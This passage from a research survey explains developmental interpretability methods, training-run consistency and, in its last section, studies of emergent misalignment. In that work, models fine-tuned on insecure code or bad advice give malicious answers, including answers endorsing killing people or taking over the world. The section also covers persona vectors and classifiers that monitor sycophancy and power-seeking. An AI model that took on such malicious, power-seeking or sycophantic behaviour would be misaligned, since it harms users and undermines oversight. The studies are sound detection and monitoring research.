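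This component accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in one layer and 0.4% in the other, and the researchers knew which heads they hoped to separate. But the same division appeared in all four training runs, each with a different random seed, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A third component had some connection to bracket matching, but it was less clear.

Per-token susceptibilities correlated very little with the tokens' losses or with the effects of ablating heads. They therefore carry information that those simpler measures don't, but it is hard to confirm by ablation what an individual value means.

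### Clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and grouped tokens by their susceptibilities. They have a theoretical reason to expect groups. In simplified form, a token's list of susceptibilities is

$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_m s_m(xy)\,\chi_m-\bar\chi$$

Here m runs over statistical patterns in the data, s measures how strongly each pattern accounts for y following x, and χ with the label m is the network's response to that pattern. The last term is a constant. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their susceptibilities should be close. They can also be close because the network doesn't distinguish the patterns behind them. The theory explains why clusters might form, but we can't use it to predict which ones because nobody can calculate the patterns for real text.

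Gordon and colleagues sampled 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all, and estimated the susceptibility of every attention head to each token. They standardized each head's values, then subtracted each token's average over the heads to remove the response that all heads share. Next they linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbors in a graph and gave more weight to links between closer tokens.

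To find clusters, a program starts at a random token and takes a random walk along the links, occasionally jumping back to the start. It ranks tokens by how often the walk visits them, then cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest. Conductance is the share of a group's link weight that leads outside the group, so a well-separated cluster has low conductance. If the best cut includes over 99% of the ranked tokens, the walk started in the dense middle of the graph, and the program discards them all. It also rejects groups of fewer than 20 tokens. It then removes the tokens it has clustered or discarded and starts again from another token.

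This produced 510 clusters. One contains 7,071 prepositions and another only 60 dashes. Asterisks used for multiplication are in different clusters from those used to format text, and the opening parenthesis in "f(x)" is in a different cluster from one that labels an answer, as in "(a)". Other clusters group different tokens, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. The network therefore responds to what a token does in its context as well as to which token it is.

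A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the labels, and people reviewed them. Gordon and colleagues also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters. In most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

As a further check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M. They counted a match if a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on tokens from other clusters. They found matches for 259 clusters, or 51%. They warn against reading much into the exact figure because the models differ, and because a token belongs to at most one cluster but can activate several features.

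The team also recomputed the graph using susceptibilities from Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The original clusters had conductance well below 1 in every model, while random groups of tokens scored about 1. This makes it less likely that the clusters are accidents of one small network. But many of the clusters consist of a single repeated token, which might stay together under many measures of similarity, so random groups are a weak baseline. When the team ran the cluster search again on the larger models, it found only 241 to 358 clusters in each. Possible reasons are that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances may be noisier, and that responses to more patterns may blur the boundaries between clusters.

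### A check against known programs

Nobody has a complete account of how even Pythia-14M works, so in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) tested susceptibilities on simple programs whose structure they could read directly. Each program reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between five states and finally accepts or rejects the string. In some programs, runs that end in acceptance share no intermediate states with runs that end in rejection, while in others they do.

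Snikkers and colleagues allowed random errors in the programs' instructions, which gave them a smooth loss to analyze. They proved that if a program keeps the outcomes apart, two blocks of its response matrix have rank at most 2, so two patterns are enough to describe each block. They also proved that a symmetry of the program produces a matching symmetry in the matrix.

They then estimated the matrices of 38,019 programs that gave the right answer on every test string. The ranks agreed with the theorem. The reverse also held in this set, since only programs that kept the outcomes apart had both low-rank blocks. All the programs gave the same answers on the test strings, so the differences between their matrices reflected differences in how the programs worked. This is strong evidence that susceptibilities can detect internal structure, though in programs far simpler than a language model.

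### Learning how particles collide

Susceptibilities can also follow a capability as it forms. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer to predict the motion of particles falling and colliding in a box. Instead of mixing in a second dataset, they gave more weight to states with a large total collision force, ψ:

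$$q_h(x)\propto q(x)\,e^{h\psi(x)}$$

One experiment used the loss as the observable and let only the attention heads vary, because they carry information between particles. The susceptibility was positive early in training, meaning more collisions in the data would have raised the average loss. It then quickly turned negative as the model's error on colliding particles fell sharply.

The result depended on the choice of observable. When all the weights could vary, the susceptibility stayed flat despite the change. Researchers who don't know which component matters could therefore miss a new capability. Testing many data shifts takes little extra compute because they can all use the same samples, but each component needs its own samples, so testing many components is expensive. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 on the 384 attention heads of one Pythia-1.4B checkpoint.

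Hitchcock and colleagues could measure the collision error directly, so they learned nothing new from the susceptibility about when the capability formed. In a second experiment, they trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate grids in which occupied squares connect the bottom to the top. They measured the susceptibility at squares that had to be occupied for a connection to exist, and predicted from it that sparser grids would make this rule easier to learn. When they retrained the model on different mixtures of grids, it learned the rule faster from data with more sparse grids and more slowly from data with fewer.

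### Influence that changes between stages

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The classical version needs the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist if the loss has zero curvature in some direction. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaced it with a covariance over samples near a checkpoint:

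$$\text{influence of } i \text{ on } j=-\text{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)$$

The Bayesian influence function is a susceptibility whose observable is the loss on another example. A negative value means that giving more weight to example i would lower the loss on example j. In tests, it performed as well as the best classical influence functions, and the compute it needed grew more slowly with model size.

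Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argued that influence should change as a network moves from one stage to the next. Suppose the posterior has a share π in one region of weight space and 1 − π in another. The covariance then includes the extra term

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,a_i\,a_j$$

where a is the difference in an example's average loss between the two regions. If both examples have a loss 2 nats lower in the second region, the term is 0.36 when the shares are 90% and 10%, rises to 1 when they are equal, and then falls again. If the loss of one example goes up while that of the other goes down, the term has the opposite sign. Influence can therefore peak or change sign during a Bayesian phase transition.

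This argument requires a posterior that covers both regions. A sampler held close to one checkpoint would reach both only if they were near each other. Lee and colleagues also consider the link between the Bayesian theory and SGD the main theoretical gap. The support for stagewise influence is therefore mostly experimental.

One of these used a two-layer linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. It first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The "dog" example at first helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, while the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example made its predictions about sparrows worse. Retraining the network without "dog" confirmed the pattern. Removing an example for only a short period changed the losses on other examples most when its estimated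 influence was at its peak.

In Pythia models, the influence of repeated pairs of tokens on one another began to grow around step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then declined. Lee and colleagues connect this to the induction circuit, but the Pythia runs that Howe tested still gained almost nothing from repeated random tokens at step 512. The early rise may be the first sign of the circuit or a simpler effect of repeated tokens. Opening and closing brackets also helped each other very early in training, then worked against each other as the models learned to tell them apart.

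In a small language model, induction heads formed much faster when training put extra weight on repeated patterns as the circuit was starting to form than when it did so earlier. An influence score from the finished model could not reveal this difference, and helpful and harmful periods might cancel out in a sum of scores over the whole run.

### How far to trust the predicted response

A susceptibility is a slope, so extrapolating from it to large changes can give badly wrong results. For the four samples in the table, replacing all the data with q′ means setting h to 1. The formula then predicts an average of −5, but the observable is never below 1 and its reweighted average is about 1.0. Baker and colleagues also warn against comparing the sizes of responses to different data shifts, because the scale of h is arbitrary.

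The samples are a more basic concern. Ji and colleagues studied LLC estimates, which use the same kind of samples as susceptibilities. In Pythia-1B, they found that the sampler's standard localization let each weight move by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. The covariance of such samples would describe networks that behave differently from the checkpoint. When localization was strong enough to preserve the predictions, only the pull toward the checkpoint shaped the samples, not the data. The covariance would then describe nearly random changes around the checkpoint.

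Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it is poorly understood how the sampler's settings affect susceptibilities. Hitchcock and colleagues chose their settings using checks that did not involve the susceptibility, which guards against tuning the sampler until it gives the desired answer. They did not systematically test whether other settings would give the same results, relying instead on the prediction about sparse grids that retraining confirmed.

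Even perfect samples would describe a posterior around one checkpoint, and training might respond differently. In a study of training-state equivalence, Truong measured responses by continuing to train. Truong points out that work on susceptibilities doesn't address whether the response is reproducible. The samples don't include separate continuations of training, which could be compared to show how much of the response is noise.

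Retraining experiments partly address this. In the largest, *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities in reverse, an approach called patterning, to reweight the training data of a 9-billion-parameter model that scores other models' answers, so that it would rely less on length and formatting. Across five retraining runs with different random seeds, its accuracy on questions where style favors the wrong answer rose by an average of 14.2 percentage points (standard error 1.2). The predicted direction of change therefore held up in real training, in a model much larger than a toy model. But these experiments restarted training with new data. To answer Truong, researchers would need to continue training from one checkpoint several times, with and without the same small data shift, and compare the change in the observable with the predicted one.

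## Do separate training runs develop alike, and is the comparison with embryos apt?

A developmental stage found in one training run is useful for monitoring another only if it recurs there. Developers usually train a large model once, so they have to rely on what smaller or earlier models did. Runs can also be alike in one respect but not another. For example, two models might learn to repeat names at the same training step but use attention heads in different layers to do it.

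### Fifty runs of Pythia

Van der Wal and colleagues used the 50 PolyPythias runs, ten at each of five model sizes, to test how similarly models develop. They trained probes to read seven kinds of information, such as part of speech and sentiment, from the models' internal states. The probes' scores began to rise around step 1,000 and had mostly leveled off by step 10,000. The curves for different sizes had an average correlation of 0.99, though curves that all start low, rise and flatten out will correlate strongly even if they differ in detail.

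The models' individual answers were less alike. The team measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The team suspects that the early peak comes from all the models choosing the same wrong answers.

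In two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, loss spiked and accuracy dropped suddenly. Like Hu and colleagues, van der Wal's team used statistics of the weights to sort checkpoints into hidden states. Normal runs passed through five states in order, while the two outliers entered one of the states too early, missed the usual next step and later fell back to an earlier state.

The outliers left the usual path long before their accuracy fell, but this was of limited use as a warning because the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably from its states. The prediction also depended on the outliers. With complete runs, it explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy at 410 million parameters but only 3% at 160 million, where there were no outliers.

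### Predictions that drift apart and come back together

Two models can both get closer to the right predictions and still move apart, if they make different mistakes. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a period of training when this happens. They used five PolyPythias runs at each size and measured the distance between two models' predictions, p and q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

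$$D(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The sum is over all possible next tokens t. Until about step 16, every model gave all tokens nearly the same probability. The runs then became more alike until step 256, as the models learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 the runs became less alike as the models learned to use context, even though each model's loss kept falling. After that they slowly converged again, with larger models converging faster. The smallest models finished about as far apart as they had been before training.

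Agreement also depended on the word. By the end of training, runs agreed closely on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they disagreed more than they had at the start. Comparing two runs only by their average loss could therefore miss large differences on unusual text. Fehlauer and colleagues also warn that the learning rate was still rising during the early phases, which may have affected when those phases occurred.

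The broad order of learning recurs even in other kinds of network. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained six seeds each of a transformer and two architectures that don't use standard attention, Mamba and RWKV. All the models first matched the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. From step 80 on, the probabilities that any two of these models assigned to the same words correlated at 0.93 or higher. These runs were short, at about 2 billion tokens each, but the same order appeared in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Since networks without standard attention heads also follow this order, observing it reveals little about which circuits a model contains.

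### Repeated stages in the learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues trained each of their two small transformers with five different seeds and divided each run into stages. The language model's first four stages appeared in all five runs, and its last stage split further in three of them. The regression model went through all five of its stages in every run.

Five runs are enough to show that the stages don't depend on one particular seed, but too few to show that they always occur. Even if 45% of runs lacked a stage, there would be about a one in twenty chance that all five had it. Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that the stages would recur with a different architecture or different data.

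### Capabilities that only some runs acquire

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used far more training runs and found that models of the same size can split into two groups. In one experiment they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. One-layer models never learned to add the longer numbers. At many larger sizes, some runs succeeded and others mostly failed. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, so a researcher who trained one model per size might see a sudden jump even though the odds of success had changed only a little.

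Another experiment tested how models turn statements into questions. "The dog that can swim will bark" should become "Will the dog that can swim bark?", but a model might learn to move the first auxiliary verb instead, and so start with "Can". The example questions in training fitted both rules. Of 80 six-layer models trained on data that mostly favored the correct rule, most applied it every time, while some never did.

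Zhao and colleagues also reset the last attention layer and the readout of a 500-million-parameter language model 80 times, each time training it further on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs scored near zero because they hadn't learned the answer format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. This is weaker evidence about whole training runs, because the 80 models shared most of their starting weights. Still, their training losses formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell which group a run belonged to.

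These splits limit what we can infer about one run from another. If 80% of runs learn a rule, two independent runs will differ in whether they learn it 32% of the time.

### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at successive checkpoints. They used four simple tasks, such as choosing which of two names completes a sentence, and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each task.

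Heads that copy the right name to the output appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, while the models were improving on the task or just before. Larger models didn't always learn the task sooner. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, and the two largest Pythia models learned it at about the same pace as the one with 160 million.

Heads also changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. To see whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues divided the finished model's circuit into three steps and measured how much the model relied on each at earlier checkpoints. The scores were generally above 50% and didn't shift sharply when heads changed function.

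Larger models scored high on the same three steps, but they used heads that detect repeated names, which the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked. The measures came from that smaller model, so they could miss steps that only larger models use. All the models also trained on the same text in the same order, which may be why their circuits formed at similar times. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

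Newer studies of separate seeds also find that when structures form is more consistent across runs than where they form. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token appeared at roughly the same checkpoints in every Pythia-14M run. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that Pythia-14M runs followed much the same path in learning to resolve ambiguous words, but the layer containing the key heads varied.

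Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested location more broadly by training 26 configurations of small transformers, most of them 50 times. They compared each head's attention pattern with those of all the heads in the same layer of another run and kept the best match. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. Even unrelated heads would score well above zero, because attention values are never negative and the method always picks the best match.

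AdamW's weight decay made heads in deeper models more alike across runs with almost no change in performance. Bali and colleagues also found that the internal state to which the heads add their outputs was more stable than the heads themselves. However, they measured this with CKA, which a few large directions can dominate.

Separate runs may learn the same features in different orientations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared training runs with different seeds, for both a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70M. It argues that two runs learn the same features, up to a rotation that lines up one run's activations with the other's. A monitor that reads a particular head or direction in one model therefore can't simply be moved to another. It is more likely to work after scoring every head in the new model for the relevant function, or fitting a rotation between the two models.

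### Waddington's valleys and Thom's sudden changes

Biologists have long asked why embryos develop so reliably. In 1940, C. H. Waddington pictured development as a landscape of branching valleys, and in his 1957 version a ball rolls down it. The ball represents a cell, and each fork is a choice between fates, such as muscle or nerve. If a small push moves the ball up the side of its valley, it rolls back. This tendency to reach the same end despite disturbance is called canalization. *A geometrical perspective on development* (2023) stresses that development also produces discrete kinds of cell, with no continuous range between them.

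Waddington meant the landscape as a metaphor, and *Global View of Bionetwork Dynamics* (2009) knew of no version that corresponded directly to data on developing cells. The mathematician René Thom gave the idea a more exact form in 1972. He connected the stages of an embryo's development with points where a potential, the height of the landscape, becomes degenerate. Consider

$$V(x)=\tfrac14x^4-\tfrac12x^2-bx$$

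When b is 0, the landscape has two valleys, at x = −1 and x = 1. Suppose the ball rests in the left one while b slowly increases. The left valley gets shallower and disappears when b reaches about 0.385. The ball then rolls from x = −0.58 to x = 1.15. A smooth change in b has caused a sudden change in the ball's position, which began when the slope and curvature under the ball were both zero.

Hoogland and colleagues cite Waddington, Thom and singular learning theory as reasons to expect a link between degeneracy and the formation of structure. But Thom's picture doesn't carry over directly. In the example, the landscape changes under a resting ball, while in ordinary training the loss landscape stays the same and the weights move across it. Thom's theory also concerns degeneracy at the boundary between stages, while the LLC curve shows how degeneracy changes over a whole stage.

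### A language model drawn as an embryo

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) took the comparison further, using the two-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. They treated tokens as cells and each token's susceptibilities as the counterpart of gene activity. Each susceptibility measures how one head responds to slightly more of that token in the data. The model has 16 heads, so every token becomes a point in 16 dimensions. The team plotted 260,000 tokens at four checkpoints using UMAP, a method biologists use on gene data. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbors, then arranges the points in two or three dimensions so that neighbors stay close together.

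| Step | What the plot shows |
|---|---|
| 900 | A long, thin body with the types of token mixed |
| 9,000 | Types still largely mixed; some spacing tokens form a separate cluster |
| 17,500 | Types form stripes; the body is thicker and the cluster touches one end |
| 49,900 | Stripes remain; the cluster is attached as a "fin" |

The two main axes match patterns that Baker and colleagues had already found in this model. The long axis runs from tokens that most heads express to tokens that most heads suppress, and the second separates repeated pairs of tokens from word endings. The second axis's share of the variance among repeated pairs rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit formed. This calculation doesn't use UMAP, so the thickening is not just an effect of the plot.

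Nobody had described the spacing fin before. It consists of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens that follow other spacing tokens, and those nearer its outer edge have more spacing tokens before them. The average susceptibilities also changed with the number of preceding spacing tokens, which suggests that the model distinguishes runs of spaces by length. Wang and colleagues have not worked out how it does this. They also think the fin depends on their tokenizer, which makes separate spaces common.

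UMAP can distort such plots. It doesn't preserve large distances, it makes sparse and dense regions look equally dense, and it can create false clusters if it is set to use too few neighbors. The team redrew the plots with a wide range of neighbor settings and ignored anything that didn't appear in all of them. This makes the fin credible as a group of similar tokens, but the width of the gap at step 9,000 means little.

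The team repeated the analysis with three more seeds. All four models had the same general layout and a spacing fin, even though different heads formed their induction circuits. The cluster broke away from the body in two of the four runs, so even a structure that recurs can form by different routes. The team compared the plots mainly by eye and studied the three additional seeds less closely than the first.

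### Where the analogy helps and where it fails

The comparison has led to work that researchers might not otherwise have done, including the search for stages in the LLC and the plots that revealed the fin. In *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023) studied networks that store patterns as memories and found that the memories form through a series of splits, much as the valleys branch in Waddington's landscape.

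Canalization suggests a sharper test, which is to disturb a network during training and see whether it returns to its usual path. Mao and colleagues did something close to this by training image classifiers on random labels before the correct ones. The classifiers' predictions soon rejoined the common path. The two groups of runs that Zhao and colleagues found also resemble separate valleys. Confirming this would require disturbing runs at different steps and finding a point after which they no longer switch groups, much as in experiments on critical periods.

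The analogy also fails in other ways. An embryo carries a genome that helps direct its development, while a new network starts with random weights and gets its structure from the architecture, the training method and the data. Tokens are also poor stand-ins for cells because they are inputs to the network, not parts of it, and they don't divide or pass anything on to descendants.

Embryos develop reliably partly because evolution favored those that did. AI developers discard settings that make training unstable, which is a weak form of selection, but they choose settings for the finished model's performance, not for the order in which its circuits form. So there is no general reason to expect a circuit to recur across training runs as reliably as a heart does across embryos, and researchers have to check each kind of structure separately.

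Finally, a cell's own genes help shape the landscape it moves through, whereas a network's developers choose its loss. They can also replace the loss partway through training, as they do when they turn a text predictor into an assistant.

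## What changes inside a model during fine-tuning and preference training?

When developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, they start from a network that already has circuits and features. Pretraining has to build these from random weights, but fine-tuning can often succeed by strengthening or weakening them. Fine-tuning is also much shorter. A Pythia pretraining run takes 143,000 steps, while some fine-tuning experiments on harmful behavior take about 40.

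The training objective also changes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the loss usually counts only the tokens in the answer. Preference training, often with direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning rewards answers the model writes, so there is no correct next token to measure a loss on.

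### Small matrices added to a large network

Researchers often leave the original weights alone. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they keep a weight matrix fixed and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

$$W = W_{\text{pre}} + BA$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. A rank-1 adapter, in which B has one column and A has one row, has 8,192. A rank-32 adapter has 262,144, or 1.6% of the number in the original matrix.

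Doubling matrix B and halving matrix A in a low-rank adapter leaves their product unchanged, so the adapter is a singular model and has a learning coefficient. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, showed that this coefficient also depends on the frozen network. A change to a layer affects predictions only if the layer's inputs vary in the direction the change acts on and the resulting difference carries through the later layers. Where either condition fails, some of the adapter's weights can vary without affecting predictions, so an adapter's rank alone does not determine its complexity. The proof approximates the network as linear around its pretrained weights.

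### Which developmental measures still apply?

Probes, crosscoders and comparisons of activations need only checkpoints, so researchers can use them at any stage of training. Susceptibilities and refined LLCs also need a loss. For reinforcement learning, Elliott and colleagues propose replacing the loss with regret. They also propose varying the reward or the starting situations, whereas earlier work varied the training data. They leave these experiments to future research.

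A sudden jump in a language model's predictions during fine-tuning is weak evidence of a phase transition inside it, because the softmax function, which converts the model's internal scores into probabilities, can turn a steady change in scores into a sharp change in probability. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and the first token's score minus the second's rises steadily from −4 to 4. The first token's probability then goes from 2% to 98%, and nearly half of that change happens while the difference moves from −1 to 1. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains a sharp jump in small fine-tuned models this way, and reports that the vectors representing the tokens had turned by only about a thousandth of a radian.

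### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers, including some about killing people or taking over the world, to unrelated questions. The team called this emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not show it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had selected after seeing results, but only 6% were on 48 questions chosen in advance.

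Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They also produced it by fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that had become more active after fine-tuning. The most influential one is normally active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them.

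Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character during pretraining. In their account, making a malicious character more active lowers the loss on bad code but also brings out the character's other behavior. The interventions are good evidence that the feature affects behavior in the finished models, but they don't show when the feature became more active. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalization as still contested.

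### Is there a sudden turn during fine-tuning?

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for the moment of change in 2025. They produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which is small enough to follow as a pair of vectors, and reported a sharp transition during training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe their main measure. It takes an adapter vector v at step t and compares the way back to step t − 5 with the way forward to step t + 5:

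$$c_t=\cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\ v_{t+5}-v_t\big)$$

A value of −1 means the vector is moving in a straight line, 0 means it has made a right-angle turn, and 1 means it has reversed. Turner's team also tracked the size of the gradient, which can spike during a rapid change.

Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied behavior instead, calculating how much of the total change in a model's answers came from different aspects of those answers. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the change and worsened last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. A sudden change in a model's answers may therefore have little to do with misalignment.

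Rao and colleagues tested the transition on Qwen2.5-14B, using risky financial advice and adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. They trained each model in three phases, with either bad, good, then bad advice or good, bad, then good advice. In the first phase of a bad–good–bad run, the rank-1 vector turned sharply near step 200. In the later phases, it swung repeatedly instead of making one isolated turn, whether the model was getting better or worse. The sharp turn in the first phase didn't coincide with a rise in misalignment.

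This counts against using the turn to predict misalignment, but it is not a clean failure to replicate. The later phases started from an adapter that had already been trained, while Turner's team started from a new one. Rao and colleagues also compared the spike in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from the rank-32 model and tested behavior only every 25 steps.

Their finding about answer length is better supported. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and further bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the team matched their lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reversed GPT-4o's misalignment in 35 training steps, and a similar check could show whether length played a part there too.

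### How much of the task does the model learn first?

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether models learn to write insecure code before they become misaligned. They fine-tuned 12 open models with two random seeds each, using rank-32 adapters, and saved about eight checkpoints per run. Any fine-tuning can weaken alignment slightly, so they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, while three other models did so with one.

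In these seven runs, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint without statistically significant misalignment. Stopping there would have kept at least 90% of task performance in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. That checkpoint came anywhere from step 8 to step 36 of 40, so misalignment appeared after the model had learned most of the task, but not always late in the run. The model may already have been slightly misaligned at that checkpoint, at a level too small to detect statistically.

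The order was different for models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task, and stopping early never preserved 90% of task performance. This is partly because the misalignment test covers harm and safety, which is close to what the models learn from the medical data.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on financial advice with five learning-rate schedules to see whether one run could be better aligned than another at the same or lower loss. Some runs seemed to be, but their advantages shrank as the researchers collected more test answers. The runs may all have reached similar solutions, or different solutions that were equally misaligned.

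When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, however, they removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. The two results are compatible because a model's task score can level off while its loss keeps falling, so the run at the lower rate may have ended with a higher loss.

Zhang and colleagues also used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answer to each question would be. The predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. The starting model therefore influences which questions get misaligned answers, but the experiment did not predict when misalignment would appear.

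The adapter's size, set by its rank, also affects misalignment. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, an article from FAR.AI, reports tests of 18 ranks from 2 to 512. Models with higher-rank adapters always learned the task better, but misalignment was greatest at intermediate ranks. The comparison is less certain above rank 192, where the team had to store the model's weights less precisely.

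| Study | Model and adapter | Training data | Measure of misalignment | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, ranks 1 and 32 | Financial advice | Answers to 8 questions | Early in the first bad phase |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 open models, rank 32 | Insecure code | 240 sentence completions | After 93% of the task, in 7 runs |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 open models, rank 32 | Medical advice | 240 sentence completions | After 38.6% of the task |
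| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-32B, LoRA | Mainly advice | Harmlessness scores | Grew as training loss fell |

It is well established that training on narrow harmful data can make a model broadly harmful, and that more of this training usually makes the problem worse. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that misalignment can return after several passes through the data even when researchers suppress the features responsible for it. The point at which misalignment begins varies. Bad advice tends to cause it earlier, and in smaller models, than insecure code does, but these datasets differ in more than their subject. The evidence for a sharp internal transition is weak. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that changing the judge or threshold used to score the same answers substantially changes the measured amount of misalignment, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

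### Following traits through fine-tuning

An overall misalignment score can hide the order in which traits change. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and tested it every two steps. On bad medical data, the model made up facts more often from step 2 and began to give more malicious answers at steps 14–16. They report that made-up facts led by 18–22 checkpoints, but that can't be the gap between these first increases, since step 16 is only the eighth checkpoint. On bad mathematics data, made-up facts increased while malicious answers stayed near zero, so an increase in made-up facts did not reliably predict an increase in malicious answers.

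Researchers can also track traits inside the model. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To find one, researchers have the model answer questions under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that discourage it. The vector is the difference between the average activations:

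$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

Adding the vector to the model's activations, which is called steering, should strengthen the trait. Projecting a checkpoint's activations onto the vector gives a score that researchers can track during training.

These directions exist long before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for four traits from 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though the one for humor had little effect even at the end. The early vectors pointed in quite different directions from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, but still steered the finished assistant. Fine-tuning can therefore change how a model uses a trait without creating a direction for it.

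Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven directions at once, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. They used four models with 7–9 billion parameters and rank-16 adapters. Every ten steps, they averaged the activations h on 115 neutral prompts and calculated the change along each direction d since the start:

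$$\Delta s_k=(\bar h_k-\bar h_0)\cdot d$$

A single pattern accounted for 78.6% of the variation between the initial training runs. It combined lower harmlessness and helpfulness with more power-seeking. The size of this change was not enough to identify misalignment. In an experiment on extreme sports, training on safe advice moved Llama 72% as far as training on dangerous advice did, but caused almost no misalignment.

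All seven scores together were much more informative. Nghiem and colleagues trained a classifier on the scores from four datasets and tested it on three others, counting a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The classifier missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. With seven random directions instead, it missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. Using a single "evil" vector missed only 3.7% but wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones.

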